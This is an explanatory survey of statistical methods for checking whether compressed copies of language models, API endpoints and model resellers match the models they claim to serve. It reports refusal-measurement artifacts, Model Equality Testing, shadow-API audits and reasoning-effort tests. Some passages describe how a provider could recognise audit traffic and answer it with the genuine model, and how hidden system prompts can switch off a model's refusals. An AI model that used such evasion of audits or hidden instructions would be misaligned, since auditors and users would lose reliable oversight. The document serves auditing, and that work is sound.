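Some reported effects of compression come from the test itself. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, examined eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. To count refusals, they first used a common method that looks for phrases such as "I can't" near the start of an answer. This method missed refusals that came after a long preamble. It also missed one model family's refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one.

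Even a corrected detector overstated the damage at 4-bit precision, where it measured a drop of 4.7 percentage points in refusals of harmful requests. After the researchers adjusted the figures using labels from two people, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The remaining non-refusals were harmless, for example because the answer was useless. The adjustment assumes that the detector errs in the same way at both precisions, but the sample of 100 labelled answers was too small to confirm this.

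The choice of scoring method can reverse a result. On one set of 2,000 questions, the 4-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B was 9.8 points more accurate than the original when the software compared the probabilities of the possible answers. When the prompt listed the answers as A and B and the software compared the probabilities of the letters, the copy was 13.6 points less accurate. Quantization had changed how often the model chose the first option, and the right answer was always listed first. Averaging over both orders of the answers reduced the loss to 7.3 points.

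Running the same compressed copy twice can also flip answers. Software often processes several questions together in a batch, and rearranging the batches changed up to 6.4% of the answers under one 8-bit method. In two of the six models tested, this changed more answers than quantization did. Rearranging the batches changed at most 0.6% of the 16-bit originals' answers.

### Copying a classifier through queries

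A bank may want to replace a credit model whose training data it no longer has. *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2019) shows how to build a copy from the original's decisions alone. The bank generates artificial applicants with random ages, incomes and other attributes, sends them to the original and records whether it approves each one. It then trains a new model on these decisions. The new model can be a different type, such as a decision tree that is easier to explain to a regulator.

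The bank can generate as many applicants as it likes, and the original gives a definite answer for each, so a sufficiently flexible copy could in theory match it exactly. But random applicants may rarely fall into one of the categories. If only 1 in 1,000 is rejected, the copy has few rejections to learn from, so Unceta and colleagues keep generating applicants until both decisions are equally common.

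They measure the result with the fidelity error, the share of N test inputs on which the two models disagree:

fidelity error = (1/N) · Σ [copy's decision ≠ original's decision]

The bracket is 1 when the decisions differ and 0 when they match. The error can be much lower on artificial inputs than on real ones. In one experiment, researchers copied a neural network that predicted whether Lending Club borrowers would repay. The copy disagreed with the original on only 4% of artificial borrowers but on 45% of real ones, even though both models had an accuracy of 63%. Since there are only two possible outcomes, one of the models must be right whenever they disagree, so about 22% of the predictions went from right to wrong and about 22% from wrong to right. A lender that compared only accuracy would have missed these changes.

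If the bank still has some real applications, it should measure fidelity on those as well. The method is harder to use on images and text, because random pixels or words rarely resemble the inputs a model receives in use.

### Copies that drop a bias

Sometimes a copy should differ from its original. Unceta and colleagues trained a neural network to classify 660 superheroes as good or bad from 177 attributes, including gender and race. To make a copy that didn't use those two attributes, they had the original label artificial superheroes with all the attributes, then removed gender and race before training the copy.

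The copy's overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 65% for the original. The original was right about 73% of female and 64% of male characters, a gap of 9 percentage points, while the copy was right about 69% and 66%, a gap of 3 points. The copy's accuracy was higher for extraterrestrials (50%, up from 25%) but lower for robots (50%, down from 67%). It disagreed with the original on 22% of the real test cases and would fail a strict test of fidelity, although it was made to disagree in some cases.

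Removing an attribute works only if the remaining attributes don't reveal it. The researchers tried to predict gender and race from the remaining attributes and found only weak links. A lender would probably find stronger ones, since income and occupation can be related to sex. *Using copies to remove sensitive data*, by the same researchers, calls the approach naïve and recommends it when nobody can retrain the original. A lender that uses it still has to test the copy for fairness.

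### Comparing original and copy item by item

A tester should decide before the comparison which dimensions matter and how large a loss is acceptable on each. Both models then receive the same items with the same settings, and the tester counts how many results got worse (w) and how many got better (b) out of n:

net loss = (w − b) / n

standard error = √( w + b − (w − b)²/n ) / n

The range of about two standard errors on either side of the net loss shows which true losses are plausible. The copy passes if the whole range is below the tolerance and fails if the whole range is above it. If the range includes the tolerance, the tester needs more items. Suppose a bank quantizes its chatbot and sets a tolerance of 2 percentage points for each test:

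| Test | Items | Worse | Better | Net loss, in points | Plausible range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 4,000 | 120 | 80 | 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.7 | pass |
| Answers harmless requests | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 1.0 | −0.4 to 2.4 | undecided |
| Answers correctly despite typing errors | 1,000 | 20 | 25 | −0.5 | −1.8 to 0.8 | pass |
| Gives the same advice when the customer's name changes | 1,000 | 70 | 20 | 5.0 | 3.2 to 6.8 | fail |

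The average net loss is 1.6 points, so a bank that applied the tolerance to the average would accept a copy that fails on fairness. A significance test isn't enough either, because the loss on harmful requests is statistically significant but within the tolerance, and the loss on harmless requests could be more than 2 points even though it isn't significant.

As in the earlier fairness test of a chatbot, the bank should also run each model twice to get a baseline for how many results change by chance. Abbas and colleagues suggest having people label the answers whose outcome changed, which would show whether the automatic grader makes different mistakes on the copy. Reading those answers also lets the bank reject a copy for one very dangerous new answer, regardless of its average score. To test robustness, the bank needs some attacks designed against the copy, because it may have weaknesses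 like those Agnihotri and colleagues found.

If the bank wants the copy to drop a bias, it should state in advance which decisions it expects to change. For a credit model, these might be the applications on which the original's decision changes when the bank changes only the applicant's sex. The bank can then check that the copy makes the same decision for either sex on these applications, and apply the usual tolerance to the rest.

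## Model Equality Testing: does an API serve the published model?

The item-by-item comparison works when a bank can run both models itself. Many companies instead pay a provider to run an open model such as Llama, and receive only its text output. The provider may have quantized the weights, added a watermark (a hidden pattern in word choice that marks text as machine-written) or switched to a cheaper model. Any of these changes would give companies less reason to rely on tests of the published weights.

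Outside monitors usually compare providers' accuracy on short questions, with each model set to choose its most likely next word. This doesn't test the longer texts most users receive, in which the model samples each word from many possibilities. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed comparing the texts themselves. An auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the endpoint and to a reference copy of the published weights, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. If the weights are secret, the auditor can use earlier answers from the same endpoint as the reference. That comparison shows whether the endpoint has changed, but not which model it originally served.

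### Measuring the distance between two sets of texts

The test needs a measure of how similar two texts are, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a very simple one, the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts agree:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i at which yᵢ = y′ᵢ

Only answers to the same prompt count as similar at all. From these counts, the auditor estimates the Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the two distributions. With N answers p from the reference and N answers q from the endpoint, the estimate is:

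MMD = [ Σ k(p, p′) + Σ k(q, q′) ] / (N(N − 1)) − 2 · Σ k(p, q) / N²

The first two sums compare each answer with every other answer from the same source, and the last compares answers across sources. The estimate is the average similarity among reference answers, plus the average similarity among endpoint answers, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both sources run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the estimate is close to zero.

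Suppose the reference produces "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the endpoint produces "the dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference texts match in two positions and the two endpoint texts match in one, for a total of 3. The four reference-endpoint pairs match in 2, 0, 1 and 1 positions, an average of 1, which doubles to 2. The statistic is 3 − 2 = 1, or 0.33 after dividing by the text length of three words.

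### Why two samples a side prove nothing

A permutation test shows whether a statistic of 1 is large. The auditor pools the texts, splits them into two new groups regardless of source, and recalculates the statistic. If the source makes no difference, the original split should look like any other. The p-value is the share of splits with a statistic at least as large as the original.

Four texts can be split into two pairs in three ways. The real split gives 1. Pairing "the cat sat" with "the dog sat" also gives 1, and pairing "the cat sat" with "a dog ran" gives −2. Two of the three splits are at least as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is 0.67, which is no evidence of a difference. With four texts the p-value can't be lower than 0.33, because the real split is always one of the three. Four texts a side is the smallest sample size that can give a p-value below the usual cut-off of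 0.05, since there are then 35 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029.

An auditor who has the weights can skip the shuffling. Gao and colleagues mostly drew two sets of answers from the reference model, calculated the statistic, and repeated this 1,000 times to see how large the statistic gets by chance. Shuffling gave similar results.

The cut-off of 0.05 sets the false alarm rate, the probability of flagging a faithful endpoint, at about 5%. The test's power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists, also depends on the size of the difference and the number of samples, so researchers have to measure it by experiment.

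### How often the test detects a changed model

In the main experiments, each test used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of 10 completions per prompt. Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models, which use 32 bits per weight, with watermarked copies and with copies at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Median power was 77.4%. A kernel that counts only identical texts did far worse, because two completions in a small sample are rarely identical. In one comparison, it detected a 4-bit copy in 5% of tests, while the Hamming kernel detected it in 93%.

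The test's power varied widely between models, which the median does not show. The test detected 4-bit copies of four Llama models at least 93% of the time, but a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B only 12% of the time. It always detected 8-bit copies of the two 70-billion-weight Llama models, but detected Gemma's 8-bit copy only 6% of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. Its power against 16-bit copies was also low, but this matters less because 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision for running a model.

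Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate, and the test's power exceeded 50% after a single pass through them. This was true even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so training on code had changed how the model wrote about unrelated subjects.

The test always distinguished models from different families. But if a provider sold Llama 3.1 70B and served the much cheaper 8B version, the test would catch it only 53% of the time. That figure is for a harder version of the test, which compares characters because many endpoints return plain text instead of tokens. More samples make detection more likely. For Llama 3 8B, going from 10 to 50 completions per prompt raised the detection rate for a 4-bit copy from 38% to 100%.

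### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful, so a test rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the tests rejected it. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

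Model Equality Testing flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: four from Amazon, four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Some deviations were large. Measured by MMD, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The findings show that undisclosed differences were common in summer 2024, but they do not show what any of these companies serves today, because providers often change their software and models. One of the nine, Anyscale, closed the endpoints in question during the study. Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the researchers published their code and data, so others can check the result.

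### What a rejection means

An endpoint can be flagged without performing worse than the reference model. On the audit's coding problems, Fireworks' flagged version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 68% of the time, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference and 6% for Perplexity's version.

A rejection also doesn't show that the provider changed the model. Gao and colleagues' test nearly always detected a change of temperature from 1 to 0.5, so an endpoint that ignored the requested temperature would appear to serve a different model. Because the Hamming kernel compares texts position by position, even a missing space can cause a rejection. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), Zhu, Ye and colleagues found one endpoint that left out the space at the start of each answer. The Hamming-kernel test rejected it every time, but only 21% of the time after they put the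 space back.

System prompts, the instructions a provider adds before the user's message, are a more common cause. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, ran five small models with and without an added system prompt. Although the weights stayed the same, adding a single space as the system prompt led Model Equality Testing to reject three of the five. They also compared the prompt token counts reported by 75 live endpoints with the counts the official chat template should produce, and 44% of the endpoints deviated. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) accordingly separates substitution from changes to an endpoint that its provider still considers to be serving the same model.

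A rejection caused by an added system prompt is a false alarm if the auditor only wants to know whether the provider runs the right weights. But the prompt may matter a great deal if the auditor wants to know whether the published model's safety results still apply, because a hidden instruction can turn off a model's refusals without changing its weights. An auditor should therefore treat a rejection as a reason to ask the provider about its settings and repeat the safety tests on the endpoint.

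### What a pass means

Passing the test is weak evidence that an API serves the published model when the test has little power, and accepting either precision reduced its power further. The table shows how often the full audit procedure rejected copies that Gao and colleagues had made.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
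| 8-bit copy | 0% | 12% | 100% | 92% |
| Watermarked copy | 12% | 45% | 50% | 6% |
| Faithful 32-bit copy | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The 20 endpoints that passed were probably not running 4-bit copies like these, but a provider could have served an 8-bit copy of either small model with almost no chance of being flagged.

The Hamming kernel also misses some differences however many samples are used, because it compares how often each word appears in each position but not which words appear together. Suppose a health chatbot answers "stop smoking" half the time and "start exercising" the other half, while a faulty copy answers "start smoking" half the time and "stop exercising" the other half. Each word appears in each position as often in the copy as in the original, so the true MMD is zero. Real models are unlikely to differ this neatly, but an MMD of zero under this kernel doesn't mean that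 two models give the same advice.

The choice of prompts also limits the result. Having a model continue Wikipedia articles reveals little about how it responds to a request for weapon instructions. A quantized copy may write about history exactly as the original does but comply with attacks that the original resists, as Agnihotri and colleagues found for Qwen3-4B. To assess safety, the auditor has to include harmful requests among the prompts and grade the answers.

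A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the audit. Ten identical requests in a row are unusual, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the provider could answer them with the genuine model and give everybody else a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) includes a related attack scenario in which the provider uses a substitute model for some requests, chosen at random.

### Testing for "close enough"

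More data would raise the power of an equality test, but would also create the opposite problem. No two deployments behave exactly alike, so with enough samples the test would reject nearly all of them, however trivial the differences. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, address both problems by reversing the burden of proof. Let D be the distance between the two distributions and θ the largest distance the user would tolerate:

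- An equality test assumes that D = 0 and looks for evidence of a difference.
- An equivalence test assumes that D ≥ θ and looks for evidence that D < θ.

Drug researchers use equivalence tests to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one. The simplest version consists of two one-sided tests, one for differences above an upper limit and one for differences below a lower limit. The bank's comparison of its chatbot with the quantized copy amounted to one of these tests, since it set only an upper limit on the loss. To rule out too large a change in either direction, the whole plausible range must lie between the two limits. If the bank tolerates a change of 2 percentage points either way in the refusal rate, a range of −0.5 to 1.5 passes and a range of −1.5 to 2.5 does not.

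Liu and Gandy extend this idea from single rates to whole distributions. Their safer version adds an allowance for sampling error to the measured distance and accepts equivalence only if the total is below θ. With θ = 0.10 and a measured distance of 0.04, an API would pass if the allowance were 0.05, but not if a smaller sample raised it to 0.08. A second version, based on a normal approximation, has more power but can accept equivalence too often when θ is small.

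The experiments used simulated data and images of handwritten digits, so an auditor would still need to check how well the tests work on text. The result also depends on the kernel. With the Hamming kernel, the chatbot that recommends smoking would pass an equivalence test at any margin, given enough samples.

The hardest part is choosing θ, because nobody knows what an MMD of 0.10 means for a chatbot's users. Liu and Gandy suggest the smallest margin at which the test reaches a chosen power. This guarantees the test is usable, but it makes the margin depend on the sample size. A bank that collected less data would tolerate a larger difference. For a safety claim, it makes more sense to start from a behaviour people can interpret changes in, such as the refusal rate.

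*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares scored behaviour in this way. The test scores each answer, for example for toxicity, and raises an alarm if the two models' scores differ by more than a tolerance. The auditor starts with a notional stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the difference exceeds the tolerance. If it doesn't, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can check after every batch and raise the alarm at 20.

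Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to remove its safety training. With the tolerance set to zero, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 samples. But the test assumes that the models are close, so failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that they are. A regulator who wanted proof would have to start by assuming that the models are not close, as Liu and Gandy do.

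### One answer per prompt

The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues is harder for a provider to recognise because it sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and uses prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The auditor also generates 100 answers to each prompt with the reference model, then scores these and the endpoint's answer. An answer's score depends on how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens was.

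The endpoint's answer then gets a rank between 0 and 1. If it scores higher than 73 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.73. For a faithful endpoint, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from this:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ( (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ )²

Here n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest rank. Four ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a value of 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. The second value is larger because that endpoint's answers are consistently unusual for the reference model.

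Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that answered anywhere from none to all of the requests with a substitute, and averaged each test's statistical power over these shares. With 100 queries per test, the rank test had an average power of 0.39 against a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.21 for the MMD test. For Llama 3.2 3B, the two were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.63. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies. Both detected hidden jailbreak prompts well, with an average power of at least 0.86 for the rank test and at least 0.75 for the MMD test.

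The rank test still treats any change in the text as a difference. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) raised the alarm thresholds of both tests until a range of legitimate settings would pass, including different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect a provider that answered 10% of requests with another model.

Their own method first finds the temperature at which the batch of answers looks most normal for the claimed model, to account for changes that affect every answer. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising. At the same 10% rate, it had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints. However, the method has weaknesses. When one deployment of the previous Qwen release was substituted for the newer model, it detected the substitution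 in 42% of audits with short answers, but in almost none with long answers and default settings. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also flagged an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt.

Cost is another concern when monitoring an endpoint continuously. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that looks for inputs for which even a tiny change to the model dramatically changes the output. By querying only these inputs, it detects changes at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only output text.

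### Comparing tool choices instead of text

AgentProv, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, is for models that work as agents and call tools, such as a calendar or an email program. It does not use the wording of the answers. Some services return only the tool call, so a text-based test has nothing to compare.

The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. One probe asks the model to schedule a team meeting on Thursday at 2pm and offers, in random order, tools named create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event, all with the same description. Any choice is correct, but training leaves each model with its own preferences. The standard audit runs 20 such probes 50 times each, or 1,000 queries in total. The statistic is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' choice frequencies, and a permutation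 test checks whether it is larger than expected by chance.

Wang and colleagues compared AgentProv with the two text-based tests. The table shows how often each test reported a difference.

| | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 630 of 630 | 630 of 630 | 630 of 630 |
| The same model twice | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Same weights, system prompt of one space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
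| Same weights, short system prompt | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Same weights, long system prompt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Same weights, instructions for an agent | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 8-bit copy | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 4-bit copy | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

All three tests detected every substitution, but AgentProv raised fewer false alarms. Over the three ordinary kinds of system prompt, its false alarm rate was 7%, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 53% for the rank test. These rates come from only 15 trials on five small models, so one more false alarm would have doubled AgentProv's rate. Still, the gap between AgentProv and the other two tests is too large for a single model to explain.

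Of nine live endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank test two and Model Equality Testing one. Five of the nine reported more prompt tokens than they should have, which suggests a hidden system prompt. AgentProv accepted four of those five. Nobody outside the providers knows which models were running, so these results can't show which test was right.

AgentProv is weaker against a provider that mixes models. It passed an endpoint where GPT-4o answered half of the requests and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini answered the rest. Wang and colleagues argue that having to serve the genuine model so often limits the benefit of cheating, but halving the use of an expensive model might still save a provider enough to make cheating worthwhile.

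AgentProv's tolerance also makes it less useful for checking whether earlier safety or fairness results still apply. A hidden prompt could weaken a chatbot's refusals without changing which calendar tool it prefers. AgentProv also accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 7B, and in tests by von Rad and colleagues, one 4-bit copy of that model kept only 72% of the original's fairness score.

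## Shadow APIs: audits of resold access to named models

An auditor can compare an endpoint for Llama with the published weights, but OpenAI and Google keep the weights of GPT-5 and Gemini secret. Neither company sells access everywhere; OpenAI's API, for example, is not available in China, Russia or Iran. Resellers offer access in such places, often at a lower price, but their customers have to trust them about which model they are using. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, tested what these customers receive.

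### Seventeen services in 187 papers

Zhang and colleagues call a service a shadow API if it sells indirect access to proprietary models, bypasses the developer's regional restrictions, issues its own keys or credits, and doesn't disclose where its answers come from. The definition excludes Microsoft's Azure, a documented sales channel, and OpenRouter, a marketplace that discloses its routing.

The researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects that called a language model's API, and 21 of these used a shadow API. They searched GitHub for the addresses of these shadow APIs, found more projects and more services, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. In total, they found 17 services in the code of 187 papers, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran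 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up the audit.

These counts show how widely researchers use shadow APIs, not how many published results are wrong. The team didn't rerun any paper's experiments.

### How the answers changed

Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models on each of three popular services, which it labelled A, E and H. It sent the same prompts to these 24 endpoints and to the official APIs.

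Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores changed the most. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services. On legal questions, its scores were 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the services. Scores for the other two models tested on these subjects changed much less.

Answers from the shadow APIs were rated more harmful than those from the official APIs in some tests and less harmful in others. The team sent harmful requests disguised by four kinds of jailbreak, and a judge model scored the harmfulness of the answers. Under one attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs, so a researcher using any of these services would have underestimated how well the attack works on the real model. Under another attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official API and 0.04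 through service A, but both numbers are so small that the difference could be chance.

### How a fingerprint names a model

To find out which models were answering, the team used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool. It asks an endpoint a fixed set of questions that different models tend to answer differently, and converts the answers into a list of numbers. It then calculates the distance between this list, a, and the stored list b of each known model:

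D = √( Σ (aₖ − bₖ)² )

LLMmap matches the endpoint to the model with the smallest distance. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the endpoint's were (3, 4). If GPT-5's were (0, 0) and a cheaper model's were (3, 2), the distances would be 5 and 2, so LLMmap would match the endpoint to the cheaper model.

For 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83%, the nearest match was not the model named:

| Model sold | Service | Nearest match |
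|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | an earlier version of the same model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning first |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A, E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o, a larger model |
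| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |

Another three endpoints matched the right model, but at more than 1.25 times the official API's distance.

The team tested LLMmap on six endpoints of its own, three honest and three dishonest. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the dishonest ones 5% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so chance can't explain 11 mismatches.

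The identities of the matched models are less certain, because LLMmap picks the nearest model on its list even if none is close. GPT-5 on services A and E lost only 2 to 8 points in competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the size of GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% on the same problems, so GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have solved them. Either LLMmap named the wrong model, or the services used different models for different requests. Cost-cutting also doesn't easily explain why four endpoints matched a newer or larger model, although service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

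### Behaviour, substitution and intent

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three claims. A changed score shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official one, but not why. A fingerprint that matches a specific other model is evidence of substitution, though not proof. They call it a deceptive model claim when a service sells that endpoint under a different model's name, but the term describes the mismatch, not the seller's intent; a reseller may not know which model its supplier runs.

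Gemini 2.5 Flash shows why the first two claims need separate tests. On three services it lost almost 47 points on MedQA, the largest failure in the study, yet its fingerprint was correct on all three. A customer who checked only the fingerprint would have missed the problem. The three scores were within a point of each other, which suggests a common cause. The researchers suspect that the services ran the real model but reduced the amount of reasoning it could do, though they couldn't identify the cause from the audit.

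### When a provider replaces only some requests

A provider that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model is harder to catch, because the other nine responses look genuine. Three methods from 2026 address this.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe IRIS, released in July. IRIS asks a model for random digits or short random strings. Language models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits, such as overusing certain digits. Before the audit, a classifier learns these habits from the genuine model and from likely substitutes. It then marks each of the endpoint's answers that would be unusual for the genuine model, and estimates the share of requests that the provider has replaced:

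share replaced = (f − a) / (q − a)

Here f is the rate of unusual answers from the endpoint, a is the genuine model's rate and q is the substitute's. If f is 20%, a is 2% and q is 62%, the provider has sent 0.18 / 0.60, or 30%, of requests to the substitute.

IRIS also calculates in advance how many requests the audit needs. If the genuine model almost never gives an unusual answer, a single one is suspicious. The number of requests needed to see at least one, with a probability of missing the substitution of at most δ, is:

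n = ln(1/δ) / (share replaced × q)

For a share of 10%, a q of 0.6 and a δ of 5%, this is 50 requests, and halving the share doubles that number. If the two models tend to give similar outputs, halving the share can quadruple the number.

*API-TAIL*, released in October, counts the answers that are very surprising to the claimed model, as the previous section described. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. For a whole answer, the score is:

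z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

If the model's own answers would average a total of 200 with a standard deviation of 20, an answer with a total of 270 scores 3.5. An answer counts as very surprising if it scores above 3 after the adjustment for temperature. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, an endpoint fails if more than 7 in 200 are very surprising. When the researchers set the threshold without allowing for settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

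The third method, also from October, is a cheap test for relays, a common name for resellers that forward requests. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask five multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number or a colour, 50 times each. They check how often the relay picks each option against stored answers from a trusted endpoint. This gives five p-values, which they combine so that one very small value can decide the result. For example, four values of 0.5 and one of 0.001 average 0.40 but give a combined p-value of 0.005. They estimated the cost for four models, at $0.003 to $0.048 per audit.

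| | IRIS | API-TAIL | Relay test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the main test | 80 | 200 | 250 |
| What the auditor needs | answers from the genuine model | the model's weights | 5,000 answers from a trusted endpoint |
| False alarm rate | 1.7% | at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints | set at 5% |
| Result for partial substitution | detects a 30% share in 85% of audits | detects a 10% share in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings | estimates a 50% share with a typical error of 6 points |

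The rows are not directly comparable because each team used different models and shares. The 85% for IRIS excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs because they were too hard to tell apart, and many of these were closely related models. The relay test's estimates come from simulated mixtures of stored answers. They become more precise with more requests, and the typical error falls below 2 points at 2,500. More requests also helped API-TAIL. On short answers, going from 200 to 400 raised its detection of a 10% share of the previous Qwen release from 33% to 62%. However, API-TAIL needs the model's weights, so it can't audit GPT-5 or Gemini.

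The relay test detects full substitution well. For the four models Miao and colleagues examined most closely, more than 99.5% of its results were correct. But like Model Equality Testing, it flags harmless changes. When the researchers added an instruction to answer in lower case or in a particular data format, the test flagged the genuine DeepSeek model in at least 99% of audits.

### Paying for more reasoning than you get

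Many models let customers choose how much reasoning to pay for. A reseller can change this setting without changing the model, so a fingerprint may not reveal it. Zhang, Zhang and Qin left reasoning effort out of IRIS because a reseller that bills by the token gains nothing by reducing it. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) objects that some resellers charge a flat subscription, and that any reseller can alter the token counts it reports.

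Their method, SWAP, published in November, needs no answers from the official API. The auditor sends the same puzzle to the reseller twice in random order, once at the paid effort and once at a low effort. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better, as in a coin toss. As in the test by Richter and colleagues, the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets repeatedly, here on the paid answer being better. The best fraction to bet is unknown, so the auditor averages over all fractions f from 0 to 1:

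stake = ∫ (1 + f)ˢ (1 − f)ᵈ⁻ˢ df

Here d is the number of pairs with a clear winner, and s is the number of those pairs that the paid answer won. The reseller passes if the stake reaches 20. If the reseller treats the requests alike, the chance of this is at most 5%. If the paid answer wins seven pairs out of seven, the stake is 31.9, so an audit can end after 14 requests.

On a test relay that the researchers controlled, SWAP passed every honest service and wrongly passed 3.7% of the downgraded ones. They then carried out 89 audits of seven commercial resellers. Sixty-nine passed, and six of the seven resellers failed at least one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite shows the different outcomes clearly:

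| Reseller | Score at paid effort | Score at low effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.06 | pass |
| C | 0.07 | 0.05 | downgrade |
| G | 1.00 | 0.93 | upgrade |

Of the 20 failures, SWAP classed 9 as downgrades and 11 as upgrades, in which the reseller apparently ran low-effort requests at a higher effort. Customers who pay by the token pay for the extra reasoning. One such reseller charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as another that respected the setting.

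Some of the 20 verdicts are weaker than others. A reseller fails unless the evidence shows that it treats the two requests differently, so a failure doesn't prove cheating. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one reseller scored 0.90 and 0.70 at the two effort levels, and another scored 0.90 and 0.72. SWAP classified the first as a downgrade and the second as an upgrade because the dividing line fell at or between their averages of 0.80 and 0.81. The honest service's scores were similar to both, at 0.95 and 0.67.

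SWAP could audit only 20 of the 27 models tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra were among the seven it could not audit, because they reason as much as a problem requires even at low effort. Telling Fable's two settings apart would have cost more than $10 per audit.

### Why a result may not last

A reseller can change its supplier the day after an audit, so passing once is weak evidence about the service a month later. Official models change too. The gap between high and low effort for Gemini 3 Flash varied from 7 to 26 percentage points over four dates in October and November 2026. Tests that rely on stored answers can therefore flag an official update as substitution. SWAP avoids this problem by comparing two answers collected at the same time.

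Long conversations cause similar errors. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that a model that takes over partway through a conversation imitates the style of the earlier replies from its first answer onward, which makes a substitute harder to recognise. Long conversations also change genuine models' answers. When Tian compared random-number answers from long conversations with references from fresh ones, the test flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of cases and the genuine Gemma 3 27B in all of them.

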